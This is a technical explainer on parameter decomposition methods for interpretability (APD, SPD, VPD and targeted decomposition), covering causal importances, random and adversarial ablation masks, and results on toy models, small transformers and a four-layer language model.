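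Here $a$ is the activation vector that enters the matrix, $\gamma_c$ is a tiny network with 16 hidden neurons in most of the experiments, and $\sigma_H$ limits the result to between 0 and 1. Each subcomponent has its own $\gamma_c$, which takes a single number as input, the amount of $a$ along $V_c$, so it can't account for what happens in later layers. If a later layer cancels a subcomponent's effect on some inputs but not others, $\gamma_c$ may have to keep the subcomponent for both kinds of input.

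### One training step

In each step, SPD runs the original network on a batch of inputs and stores its outputs and activations. It predicts an importance for every subcomponent on every input, draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each, and computes a mask:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

The mask is thus equally likely to fall anywhere between $g_c$ and 1. SPD multiplies each subcomponent by its mask, adds the results to make new weight matrices, and runs the network with them. It then does the same with one matrix replaced at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal. The loss is

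$$L = L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 D_{\text{all}} + \beta_2 D_{\text{single}} + \beta_3 \sum_c g_c^{\,p}$$

where the two $D$ terms measure how far the masked outputs depart from the original ones. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance functions together. Bushnaq and colleagues found one random draw per step to be enough.

Suppose a network has one output and two subcomponents. On a certain input, A produces the whole output, which is 1, and B contributes nothing because the feature it reads is absent. Suppose also that the predicted importances are 0.9 and 0.2, and the random numbers 0.5 and 0.25. The masks are

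$$m_A = 0.9 + 0.1\times 0.5 = 0.95, \qquad m_B = 0.2 + 0.8\times 0.25 = 0.40.$$

The masked output is 0.95, and its squared error is 0.0025. With $p=1$, the penalty is $1.1\,\beta_3$. Lowering $g_B$ reduces the penalty and never affects the output, so training pushes $g_B$ to 0. Lowering $g_A$ also reduces the penalty, but it raises the average error, which is $(1-g_A)^2/3$. If $\beta_1$ is 1 and we ignore the single-matrix term, the best $g_A$ satisfies $1-g_A = 1.5\,\beta_3$. At $\beta_3 = 0.003$, which Bushnaq and colleagues used for the five-feature network, the best $g_A$ is 0.9955. If $\beta_3$ is 0.67 or more, the best $g_A$ is 0, even though A produces the entire output.

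The coefficient therefore sets how large an effect must be to count. At 0.003, a subcomponent that contributed 0.05 to the output would get an importance of 0. Bushnaq and colleagues note that any $\beta_3$ just above zero would work in an ideal case where unneeded mechanisms have no effect on the output, but interference rules out that case in networks that use superposition.

If either of two subcomponents would be enough to produce the output, SPD can mark either one as important and the other as unimportant, with the same loss. The explanatory post *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* lists such redundancy among the method's open questions.

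### Why the masks are random

*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* shows how a false decomposition could pass a simpler test that sets each mask to exactly $g_c$. APD did something close to this.

In the five-feature network on which APD failed, the extra copying layer is a 2×2 identity matrix. Its rank is two, so a correct decomposition has two subcomponents, both nearly always active. A false decomposition could use five, one for each corner of the pentagon, with importance functions that switch on only the one matching the current feature. The output would be right with one active subcomponent instead of two. The five add up to 2.5 times the identity, so two more subcomponents, which are never active, would supply −1.5 times the identity to match the original matrix.

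The output is right when all the unneeded pieces are absent, and also when they are all present. Random masks expose the problem because they leave in different amounts of each. For a hidden vector of length 1, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{1.5 + 2.25}{12} \approx 0.31,$$

where 1.5 comes from the other four corners, 2.25 from the filler, and 1/12 is the variance of a random number between 0 and 1. The copied vector is typically off by more than half its length. At $\beta_3 = 0.003$, avoiding one active subcomponent saves far less than this error adds to the loss.

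Training with random masks also shrinks spare subcomponents to almost nothing, because any weight left in them would disturb the output. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 is still partly present in most draws, so it keeps receiving a training signal, whereas in APD a component outside the top $k$ received none from the output.

### Results on the toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on the networks that APD had been trained to decompose, and on harder versions. For the superposition models, they again compared the pieces with the columns of $W$:

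| Network | Direction match (MMCS), APD | Direction match, SPD | Relative length, APD | Relative length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with identity matrix | failed | 1.000 | failed | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity matrix | failed | 1.000 | failed | 1.031 |

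SPD almost eliminates the shrinkage. The direction match is also more informative than it was for APD, because all the columns of a rank-one matrix are parallel, so no subcomponent can match two corners of the pentagon. SPD used five of the 20 subcomponents available for the five-feature network, and the result held across random seeds.

SPD found two subcomponents in the identity matrix of the smaller network, where five features pass through, and ten in that of the larger, where 40 do. This is good evidence for Braun and colleagues' argument that components which must sum to the weights will not split to match the inputs. But infinitely many pairs of rank-one matrices add up to a 2×2 identity, and the loss does not favour the pair that SPD found, so only the sum of the subcomponents can be canonical.

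For the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, SPD split the MLP's first matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per input. When the researchers switched on a single input at a strength of 0.75, only the matching subcomponent became active. Each subcomponent used nearly the same neurons, in nearly the same proportions, as the original network did for the corresponding function, without the traces of other functions that APD had left. SPD had exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix in this run, so it had none to spare for splitting the first matrix further.

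The decomposition split the second matrix into 50 subcomponents that were active together, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues now treat it as one component. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives a general condition that helps explain this. Pieces can be removed separately only if the features they read are close to perpendicular, or if something later in the network filters out the interference. Here, a hundred functions can't all be perpendicular in a space of 50 neurons, and no nonlinear step follows the second matrix to filter out the interference.

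A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' forum post objected that SPD had therefore explained the easy matrix and revealed nothing about the interesting one. They also expected trouble with the output matrices of transformer MLPs, which connect directly to the model's predictions. The criticism of the toy result is fair, since reading 100 inputs from 1,000 dimensions involves little interference. The prediction about transformers has held up less well, because SPD's successor found specialised subcomponents in such matrices. But one author concedes, in a discussion of Bushnaq and colleagues' later work, that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all were used at every position.

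SPD also worked on networks whose neurons are spread over several layers. In a network with 25 neurons in each of two layers, it found subcomponents for all 100 functions in both layers, and one rank-50 component across the two output matrices. It also found the corresponding pieces in a new network that computes 102 functions with 17 neurons in each of three layers. APD had struggled with networks deeper than two layers. However, SPD's results for these deeper networks depended on the random seed, and in the two-layer network the pieces' contributions were consistently a little too large, for reasons the researchers don't understand.

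### Choosing the penalty

SPD's settings needed less tuning than APD's, mainly because users don't have to guess how many parts are active. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a summary from Goodfire, where the authors now work, still reports "non-trivial sensitivity". The penalty coefficient ranged from 0.003 for the five-feature network to 0.000005 for the three-layer one.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several ways to choose the coefficient for networks whose mechanisms are unknown. One can check that the decomposed network performs almost as well as the original, and that its error is no larger than interference would explain. One can also insert an identity matrix into a language model and see whether SPD returns it as a single component. This test helps calibrate the coefficient, but a value that recovers a simple, always-active mechanism may not suit rare ones.

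They showed the effect of a poorly chosen coefficient by decomposing the 100-function network at several values of $\beta_3$. When the coefficient was too low, several subcomponents of the first matrix were active for each input. When it was too high, importances that should have been 1 were far lower, and the output no longer matched the original network's. The second matrix also split into about one piece per input, much as it had with APD. It seemed that the coefficient could determine whether this matrix was treated as one part or a hundred.

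In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of that splitting to an implementation detail. A function that is flat below 0 gives no gradient there, so a subcomponent could get stuck at an importance of 0. To prevent this, the 2025 version gave $\sigma_H$ a slope of 0.01 below 0. If $\gamma_c$ returned −10, the importance became −0.1, and the mask could be negative. This made training unstable, although the researchers had thought it harmless because scaling a part that has no effect shouldn't matter. The newer version holds the importance at 0 and passes back a small artificial gradient, and the splitting "largely disappears".

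This correction removes the clearest example of the penalty splitting a part in SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that they had raised the coefficient, not the number of subcomponents, so the example was not quite the feature splitting seen in SAEs. However, they don't say how much splitting remains. The correction also doesn't stop importances from falling below 1. The two-subcomponent example shows that this will happen at a high enough coefficient even when no mask is negative.

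### Two small transformers

Christensen and Smith applied SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025). They first had to change the importance function so that it could use information from other positions. A function that sees only one token's activation can give both instances of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" the same importance, although the second probably matters more for what follows.

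They trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on sequences of 64 tokens. A special token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. This requires a two-step circuit called an induction head. In the first layer, the position after the special token attends to it and stores the information that the special token came before. In the second layer, the final position attends to the position with that information and copies its token as the prediction.

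Each layer has query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends, and a value matrix, which determines what it copies. SPD had 100 subcomponents for each of the six matrices. It used a single subcomponent in each of five matrices, mostly at the positions where the circuit needs it, and 11 in the second layer's value matrix. About five of those 11 were active at the token to be copied. Christensen and Smith think this matrix needs more because it must distinguish 128 possible tokens. It isn't obvious whether the 11 are separate mechanisms or pieces of one.

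Keeping only the important subcomponents barely changed the output (KL divergence of about 0.0001). Christensen and Smith also compared the attention patterns with the originals and found a divergence of only 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. The first-layer difference may be harmless, since the final prediction depends on few of that layer's positions, but it shows that internal behaviour can differ even when the output is nearly the same. An intervention on the original mechanism gives better evidence for the first step. Removing position information from the relevant query reduced its attention to the special token from 1.0 to 0.09.

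Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. SPD kept 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP, two were active only for parts of Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". When they removed the corresponding directions for one athlete from the original weights, the probability of the correct sport fell sharply for that athlete, while other facts were largely unaffected. The edited model could still produce "Tiger Woods" when prompted for golf's most famous athlete.

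They suggest that the network may store these facts in its first MLP. The edit shows that the directions matter, but they might only help the model recognise the names. To tell the difference, one could test whether the edited model still gives other facts about Bryant correctly, such as his team.

With so little data, SPD also tended to produce computations that the original network doesn't perform. A few subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" directly, and SPD would then treat nearly everything before them as unnecessary. To prevent this, Christensen and Smith replaced random subsets of layers during training, so that such shortcuts could not rely on the rest of the decomposed network. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) later took another approach to decomposing a network for selected inputs, and added one high-rank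 component to handle all other data.

Christensen and Smith call their evaluation qualitative and specific to these tasks. Bushnaq and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that no work using SPD, including Christensen and Smith's, had measured the effect of ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

### What a low average error can hide

If the average error over all possible masks were exactly zero, every combination of ablations would be safe. In practice it is never exactly zero, and then the average says little about the worst case. Suppose 100 subcomponents all have an importance of 0 on some input. Half of them add 0.1 each to the output and half subtract 0.1, so they cancel when all are present or all absent. Under random masks, the mean squared error is

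$$\frac{100\times 0.1^2}{12} \approx 0.083.$$

Keeping the 50 positive subcomponents and removing the 50 negative ones changes the output by 5, for a squared error of 25, which is 300 times the average. With $n$ such subcomponents, the ratio is $3n$. Taking more random draws hardly helps, because almost all of them keep similar amounts of the positive and negative subcomponents.

Random masks also rarely test the case that matters most for a short explanation, in which only the important subcomponents remain. The chance that 100 independent masks all fall below 0.1 is $10^{-100}$. To address this, Christensen and Smith added a loss with every mask set to its minimum, but that covers only one more combination of masks.

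Bushnaq and colleagues found that this was a practical problem when they moved from toy models to language models. If a decomposition was trained only with random masks, an optimiser could find combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose ablation made the output worse than random guessing. Their next method runs such an optimiser during training.

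## Testing parts by ablating everything else

How much an ablation test proves depends on which combinations of parts it removes. The most lenient test keeps the parts that an input needs, removes all the others together, and checks that the output stays the same. A decomposition can pass this test even if it has nothing to do with how the network works.

### Experts and lookup tables

Braun and colleagues describe one such decomposition. Suppose a network $\theta^*$ has many abilities, and somebody trains a separate expert network of the same shape for each of them. $P_1$ can translate, $P_2$ can do arithmetic, and so on. The experts' weights need not resemble those of the original network and won't add up to them, so a last part makes up the difference:

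$$P_C=\theta^*-\sum_{c=1}^{C-1}P_c$$

The parts now sum exactly to $\theta^*$. On a translation task, $P_1$ alone gives the right output, and so do all the parts together. The lenient test therefore accepts a decomposition with one active part per task, even though the parts describe only the experts, not the original network.

Bushnaq and colleagues take the idea to its limit by making up one part per input. For each input $x$, they choose low-rank weights $\theta_x$ that happen to give the network's output on $x$, and count them as important only on $x$. A filler again corrects the sum. This doesn't require looking inside the network, and it produces a lookup table of the dataset that won't work on new inputs.

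A network with only two weights is enough to show the problem. The weights are 2 and 1, and the network multiplies each by one of its two inputs and adds the results. It outputs 3 on the input (1, 1) and 1 on the input (1, −1). The made-up weights (0, 3) also give 3 on (1, 1), and the made-up weights (0, −1) also give 1 on (1, −1). The filler must then be (2, −1). On the input (1, 1), only the part (0, 3) is supposed to matter:

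| Parts kept | Sum of their weights | Output on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) only | (0, 3) | 3 |
| All three | (2, 1) | 3 |
| (0, 3) and (0, −1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (0, 3) and the filler | (2, 2) | 4 |

Each of the two unneeded parts changes the output by 1, in opposite directions, so the changes cancel when both are present. Removing one without the other exposes the error. The experts fail in the same way, because keeping $P_1$ and $P_2$ means adding the weights of two unrelated networks, which would normally ruin both.

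Parts that each match a single input can still give the right output for every combination. For example, splitting the same two weights into (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5) gives one part per input. This split passes every test because the two inputs are perpendicular, so each part contributes nothing on the other input. The number of mutually perpendicular inputs can't exceed the number of dimensions, so this kind of split can't give every input in a large dataset its own part.

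For SAEs, a dictionary that lists the data has a long description because the dictionary's own bits are counted. The losses used in parameter decomposition don't count those bits. Naming one active part out of a million takes 20 bits, while naming 50 out of 10,000 takes more than 600, so by that count a lookup table has a much shorter description. The requirement that the parts sum to the weights doesn't exclude the table either, since a filler part can always make up the difference. The limit on the number of parts would exclude a literal table of billions of tokens, but it would still allow a coarser table with one part for each common phrase. The requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination rules out both tables.

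### Combining explanations

Bushnaq and colleagues call a decomposition mechanistically faithful if every set of parts that includes the important ones reproduces the network's output. APD's assumption of parameter linearity already included this condition, but APD's training tested only what happens when all the unimportant parts are removed at once.

The stricter condition changes which parts count as important. Suppose two parts push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both count as unimportant under the lenient test. Removing only one changes the output, so both are important under the stricter condition. The explanation becomes longer, but it includes two things that the network does on that input.

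The main practical benefit is that explanations of single inputs can be combined. If the parts in $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$, and the parts in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$, then all of them together should work for both inputs:

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f(x_1\,|\,\theta^*),\qquad f\Big(x_2\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f(x_2\,|\,\theta^*)$$

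This follows from the definition. Any part in $S_2$ but not in $S_1$ is unimportant on $x_1$, so leaving it in is one of the permitted combinations. In the two-weight example, combining the made-up explanations gives the weights (0, 2), which output 2 instead of 3 on one input and −2 instead of 1 on the other.

A researcher could then explain how the network processes a few texts, merge those explanations into an account of a narrow behaviour such as closing brackets, and merge several such accounts into larger ones. Bushnaq and colleagues hope that this could eventually lead to a description of a whole network. They are not sure that their decomposition is robust enough for this, mainly because nobody knows how much robustness merging requires.

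### Searching for the worst ablation

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition, which they abbreviated to VPD because APD was taken. VPD keeps the rank-one subcomponents, causal importances and masks of SPD and adds a search for the most damaging masks.

It also handles parameter faithfulness differently. SPD penalised any gap between the subcomponents and the original weights. VPD makes the gap a part in its own right, with one remainder for each matrix:

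$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_c U^l_c\,(V^l_c)^\top$$

The parts therefore sum to the weights by definition. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the output has to stay nearly the same when some or all of the remainder is removed. The remainder can have any rank and could therefore contain complicated computations, so a heavy penalty keeps it small.

A single transformer predicts all the importances. It receives the activations entering every matrix at every position in the text, including later ones. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model they decomposed. A function of this size could probably reproduce the right output just by choosing which subcomponents to keep. Bushnaq and colleagues report that it is easy to train for almost perfect reconstruction from the important subcomponents alone, but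 that this wouldn't show that the decomposition had captured more of the network's computation. They therefore leave that test out of the training loss.

The mask of a subcomponent is still $m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$, with $r_c$ between 0 and 1. One part of the loss draws $r_c$ at random, as SPD does. In another part, with equal weight, an optimiser called the adversary chooses the values that do the most damage:

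$$\max_{r}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x\,|\,W),\,f(x\,|\,W'(r))\big),\qquad W'(r)=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top+r_\Delta\,\Delta$$

The adversary uses gradient ascent to choose the masks. It runs the masked network, computes the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to each $r$, and shifts every $r$ in the direction that increases the divergence, clipping values to the range from 0 to 1. After three such updates, the subcomponents and the importance function take one step to reduce the divergence under the resulting masks. If an unimportant subcomponent can increase the divergence, training has to make it harmless on those inputs or raise its importance. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 is always fully present, so the adversary can't change its mask.

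Bushnaq and colleagues try to keep the adversary from exploiting quirks of a single text. In training, each of the 64 slots in a batch has its own values of $r$ for each position, and these values carry over to the next batch while the texts change. An update typically moves a value by about 0.01, so crossing the whole range takes more than 30 batches. This favors masks that do damage on many texts. Evaluation uses a fresh search, in case the adversary used in training got stuck, and this search has to find a single set of masks for all the texts in a batch.

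The random masks remain because they prevent training from stalling early on, and from improving results on the worst combinations by making typical ones worse. The other terms of the loss penalise large importances, a large remainder, and subcomponents that are needed for many inputs. The next section covers the last of these terms.

### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model on which they also tested transcoders. The model was trained on The Pile, a large collection of text and code. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the embedding matrices, which hold more than half of the parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 stayed live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. Each token required an average of 205 live subcomponents, or about 2% of them.

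The number of live subcomponents varies a good deal between layers. The second layer has only 848, while its six matrices have a combined rank of up to 4,608. Trained matrices usually come close to full rank. If these do, most of the directions in that layer's weights must lie in the remainder or in subcomponents that the decomposition treats as never needed.

Another language model labelled each subcomponent from up to 30 examples. Some attention subcomponents respond to the first token of a text, to closing brackets in code and mathematics, or to indentation at the start of a line. Others received labels such as "lack of clear pattern".

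Bushnaq and colleagues measured cross-entropy under several kinds of masks to see how much of the model's ability the decomposition preserves. They also worked out how much of the original training would have given the same loss. Every row of the table except the first leaves out the remainder.

| What remains of the network | Cross-entropy | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
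| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The figures in the last column look harsh because the end of training lowers the loss very little, so a rise of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to losing 18% of the training. The only comparable figure that Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by an SAE with 16 million latents. VPD reaches a similar figure while replacing nearly every matrix in its network, though the models are too different for this comparison to prove much.

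The table also shows that the supposedly unneeded subcomponents together still contribute something useful. Keeping only the important ones raises the loss by 0.23, and restoring random amounts of the rest then lowers the loss by 0.10.

The earlier comparison with end-to-end transcoders is more favourable to VPD. When only the important subcomponents of the MLPs were kept, loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols. The best transcoders did better under the conditions they were trained in, where loss rose by 0.18 with 32 active latents and 0.23 with 16. Bushnaq and colleagues see VPD's larger rise as the downside of not learning to compensate for particular errors. VPD was also trained under varied conditions, because each training step masks a different random selection of matrices. Oddly, the rise of 0.32 to 0.42 for the MLPs alone is larger than the 0.23 for the whole network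 in the table, so the two evaluations must differ in some way.

The search for damaging ablations gave the worst results. Using a batch of 128 texts, Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary take more and more steps:

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original network |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of about 8. The 160-step search therefore found a combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose ablation is far worse than replacing the network with uniform guessing. After 20 steps, the masked network generates text that is not entirely nonsensical. Training used only three steps per batch, although the masks carried over from one batch to the next.

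Training with the adversary still made a clear difference. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the run without it, with otherwise the same settings. The resulting decomposition did much worse, especially when $r$ was small and little remained of the unimportant subcomponents, a case that random masks rarely produce.

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the trained decomposition only partially meets the any-combination requirement. It adds that nobody has yet tested whether these methods separate intended connections from interference in a network where the interference is known. The toy models in earlier sections had known features, but passing those tests doesn't show whether the methods can make this separation, which is what matters for judging how much robustness to expect.

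### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that in a network with superposition, even the right decomposition would not survive every attack.

In theoretical models of computation in superposition, a layer contains more circuits than neurons, and only a few circuits are in use on any input. Each idle circuit still adds a little noise. If $n$ idle circuits each add $\varepsilon$ with a random sign, most of the noise cancels, and the total is typically about $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. An adversary that may remove any of them can delete the ones with negative contributions, which leaves about $\varepsilon n/2$. With 10,000 idle circuits, that is 50 times the usual noise, and it can easily change the output.

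The previous section used a similar sum to show how a low average error can hide a flaw in a decomposition. Here the decomposition has no flaw, and the noise comes from the network. Withstanding an unlimited adversary would require counting every idle circuit as important on every input. The description would then be complete but useless, because it would list nearly the whole network.

Sharing masks between texts is meant to solve this. The signs of the noise change from one text to the next, so masks that make the noise add up on one text should do little on another. Shared masks can still exploit a real flaw, such as a filler that corrects the sum of made-up parts, because the flaw would do damage on many texts at once.

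By this reasoning, the results at 160 and 320 steps look like more than noise, because the adversary had to use the same masks for all 128 texts. It may have fitted some noise, since it could adjust tens of thousands of values, but a divergence of 40 seems too large for noise to explain entirely. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they suspect that much greater robustness is possible. They suggest a better search, which could concentrate on the combinations of subcomponents that matter for other texts in the same batch.

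Part of the failure may occur because the test is too strict in another way. VPD represents a rank-two mechanism as two subcomponents, which researchers can group after training. The adversary can remove one and keep the other, even though researchers would have no reason to remove half a mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters in practice.

They have no general answer to how much robustness is enough, and propose judging it by the intended use. Suppose somebody wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing subcomponents that matter only in texts about biology. The edited model should behave normally on everything else. Because the ablation was chosen for its connection with biology, it is very unlikely to match the noise that would make the model fail on some unrelated text. Even if it did, the model would fail on that text and few others. The decomposition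 is good enough if the ablations people are likely to make avoid the combinations that fail on the inputs they care about.

This standard is sensible for editing a model. It is less helpful for deciding whether the parts are the network's own, because the same decomposition could be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Bushnaq and colleagues partly accept this point. They write that idle circuits are somewhat involved in computing the output, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful, but they think the much shorter description is usually worth the loss in faithfulness. They also suggest replacing the nearly all-or-nothing importances with a sliding scale, so that the same decomposition could give either a short, rough account of an input or a long, accurate one.

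### Trouble with larger models

The largest model anyone has fully decomposed this way is still tiny. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried VPD on single matrices from the pretrained models GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. They showed a language model four examples that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out, which guessing would get right 20% of the time. For VPD, the language model was right 37% of the time on GPT-2, but only 20% and 22% on the two larger models. For their own method, which ties each rank-one piece to a latent in a sparse dictionary, it was right between 57% and 68% of the time.

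They also tested editing by picking a feature from an SAE trained on the matrix's output, removing the subcomponents most closely linked to it, and measuring how well the change stayed confined to that feature. VPD did no better than removing random subcomponents on any of the three models. Their own method did about three to seven times better than random.

Cao and colleagues argue that an error in the final output gives too weak a signal to train on when the matrix lies many layers earlier. Adding a loss for the matrix's own output raised VPD's scores on the odd-one-out test slightly, but not enough to catch up. When they added VPD's ablation losses to a transcoder, it generally got worse.

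The editing test probably puts VPD at a disadvantage because it judges edits by features of the matrix's immediate output, which VPD doesn't try to preserve unless it affects the final output. Neither test measures whether the output survives arbitrary ablations, which VPD trains for. Cao and colleagues also used the same penalty coefficient for all three models, though VPD's coefficient usually needs tuning. Their conclusions stayed the same when they repeated the comparison with a version that adjusts the coefficient automatically. The near-chance scores on the odd-one-out test are harder to attribute to an unfair comparison, so there is little evidence so far that VPD finds meaningful parts in models with billions of parameters.

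### Decomposing a network for chosen inputs

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed targeted parameter decomposition, which takes less compute. It searches only for the subcomponents that the network needs to process a chosen set of inputs, and leaves everything else in a remainder.

Running an ordinary decomposition on only the chosen inputs, as in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* for two sentences about athletes, can leave some weights unconstrained, because a narrow set of inputs uses only some directions in activation space. In the toy model with five features, a decomposition trained only on feature 2 gets the weights for that feature right, but it can put any values in the weights for the other four, because those weights only multiply zeros. Removing such a subcomponent from the real network would have unpredictable effects on other inputs.

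Targeted decomposition therefore trains on two streams of data. On the target inputs, the adversary may remove any amount of the remainder, so the subcomponents have to produce the output by themselves. On ordinary text, the whole remainder always stays in place. The penalty on importances applies to both streams but exempts the remainder, so training moves any mechanism that the target inputs don't use into the remainder. Training also discourages the subcomponents from interfering with ordinary text.

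Vigouroux and Sharkey first checked the method on the network that computes 100 functions. When they targeted three inputs, it found exactly the three matching subcomponents in the first matrix. It worked with as few as five subcomponents per matrix and in about 500 training steps, while the full decomposition needs at least 100 subcomponents per matrix and takes 2,500 steps.

They then returned to the four-layer language model and decomposed it on just two inputs, the lines of Python code "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The decomposition found 77 subcomponents. They also decomposed the model on each line separately to see whether the results agreed. Of the 77 subcomponents, 18 had a close match only in the numpy decomposition and 19 only in the pandas one. Another 32 had a close match in at least one of the two and apparently served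 both lines. The other eight had no close match. Runs with different random seeds also agreed well, better than full decompositions do.

The full decomposition of the same model uses at least 1,708 subcomponents on those two lines, 22 times as many. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute much of the difference to merging. If two mechanisms in the same matrix are always active together and by the same amounts on the target inputs, a single rank-one piece can replace both. How finely the method divides the network therefore depends on the chosen inputs. In the toy model with an identity matrix, targeting one feature returns a single rank-one piece, while targeting three features returns the whole rank-two matrix.

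A broader experiment targeted CSS, the language that styles web pages. Using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition, the method found 1,638 subcomponents, of which about 90 were active per token. Under attack, the KL divergence on CSS was 0.45, compared with 0.83 for the full decomposition after 20 steps on general text, although CSS may simply be easier to predict. When Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a model with only these subcomponents, its predictions on CSS stayed fairly close to the original model's (a divergence of about 0.6). On other programming languages and on English, the divergence was 2 or more, and the model tended to repeat one word.

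Removing all 1,638 subcomponents from the original model would harm its performance on far more than CSS, because the model also uses many of them on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead searched for subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One helps predict units such as "px" after a number. Another is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such a subcomponent made the model worse at CSS and left its performance on other languages almost unchanged.

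The most convincing experiment used a larger model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The decomposition for the two lines of Python yielded 248 subcomponents. Removing the subcomponents specific to one line erased the model's completion of that line, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When the decomposition was trained without ordinary text, removing its subcomponents had heavy side effects.

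Vigouroux and Sharkey then took two pairs of subcomponents in one layer, each with one subcomponent for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the directions that the two write to. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including within ordinary code. On most other tokens, the divergence stayed below 0.1. They had chosen the two pairs beforehand and tried no others. The training loss does not reward subcomponents for working after such a swap, so this result is better evidence than any reconstruction score that they carry out the steps attributed to them. However, short memorised phrases are an easy target, as Vigouroux and Sharkey point out, and general knowledge may be much harder to edit.

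They found another weakness, which affects full decompositions too. Suppose a network has two mechanisms, A and B, and either is enough to produce the right output. The penalty on importances favours marking only one of them, say A, as important. The adversary can't expose the omission, because A is present in every combination it tries. The decomposition then meets the definition of mechanistic faithfulness, even though it leaves out one of the two mechanisms. Someone who removed A to erase a fact would find that the model could still produce it using B.

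To look for such cases, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed a subcomponent from the full model and from a reduced model containing only the important subcomponents, then compared the effects. If the subcomponent matters only in the reduced model, something in the rest of the network can probably replace it. They tried this on a small model that they had forced to learn the same copying task in both attention layers by switching each layer off at random during training. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents. The test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, but it gave some evidence that the CSS decomposition had also missed redundant mechanisms. It gave no such evidence for the two lines of Python.

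## How coefficients and measures of simplicity set the size of a part

Ablation tests rule out many false decompositions, but they can't determine how large the parts should be. If a network tolerates the removal of any combination of two parts, it tolerates losing both at once, so a decomposition that joins them into one part also passes. Even the undivided network passes as a single part, because it is needed on every input, which leaves nothing to remove. The size of the parts therefore depends on the rest of the loss, specifically its coefficients and how it measures simplicity.

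### The two limits of the resolution coefficient

In APD's idealised loss, each active component takes $\log_2 C$ bits for its index, where $C$ is the number of components, and $\alpha$ bits for each unit of rank. Braun and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as controlling the resolution of the decomposition. At $\alpha=0$, only the indices take up bits. A single component needs no index, since $\log_2 1=0$, so everything merges into one component that contains the whole network. As $\alpha$ grows, unneeded rank adds more bits, and Braun and colleagues conclude that in the limit every component has rank one.

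This upper limit does not apply to two rank-one pieces that are active on exactly the same inputs. Merging them saves an index and never brings in unneeded rank, so it shortens the description at any finite $\alpha$. For example, if every input needs all of the 2×2 identity matrix in the toy model, the matrix stays a single component of rank two however much $\alpha$ is raised.

SPD and VPD start from rank-one subcomponents, so $\alpha$ plays no role in their training. Researchers use it later, when they group the subcomponents into larger components. Apollo Research described this two-stage plan in its forum post announcing APD, and in 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues published an algorithm for the second stage.

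### When two parts become one

The algorithm first rounds every causal importance to 0 or 1, with anything above 0.01 counting as 1. A group of subcomponents is important at a token position if any of its members is. For $k$ groups, the description length is

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha\, r_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the number of positions at which group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it, which stands in for its rank.

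Merging groups 1 and 2 saves one index, or $\log_2 k$ bits, wherever both are important. Wherever only one is important, the description must now include the other's rank as well. If we ignore the small change in $k$, merging shortens the description when

$$s_{\text{both}}\log_2 k>\alpha\,(r_2\,s_{\text{only 1}}+r_1\,s_{\text{only 2}}).$$

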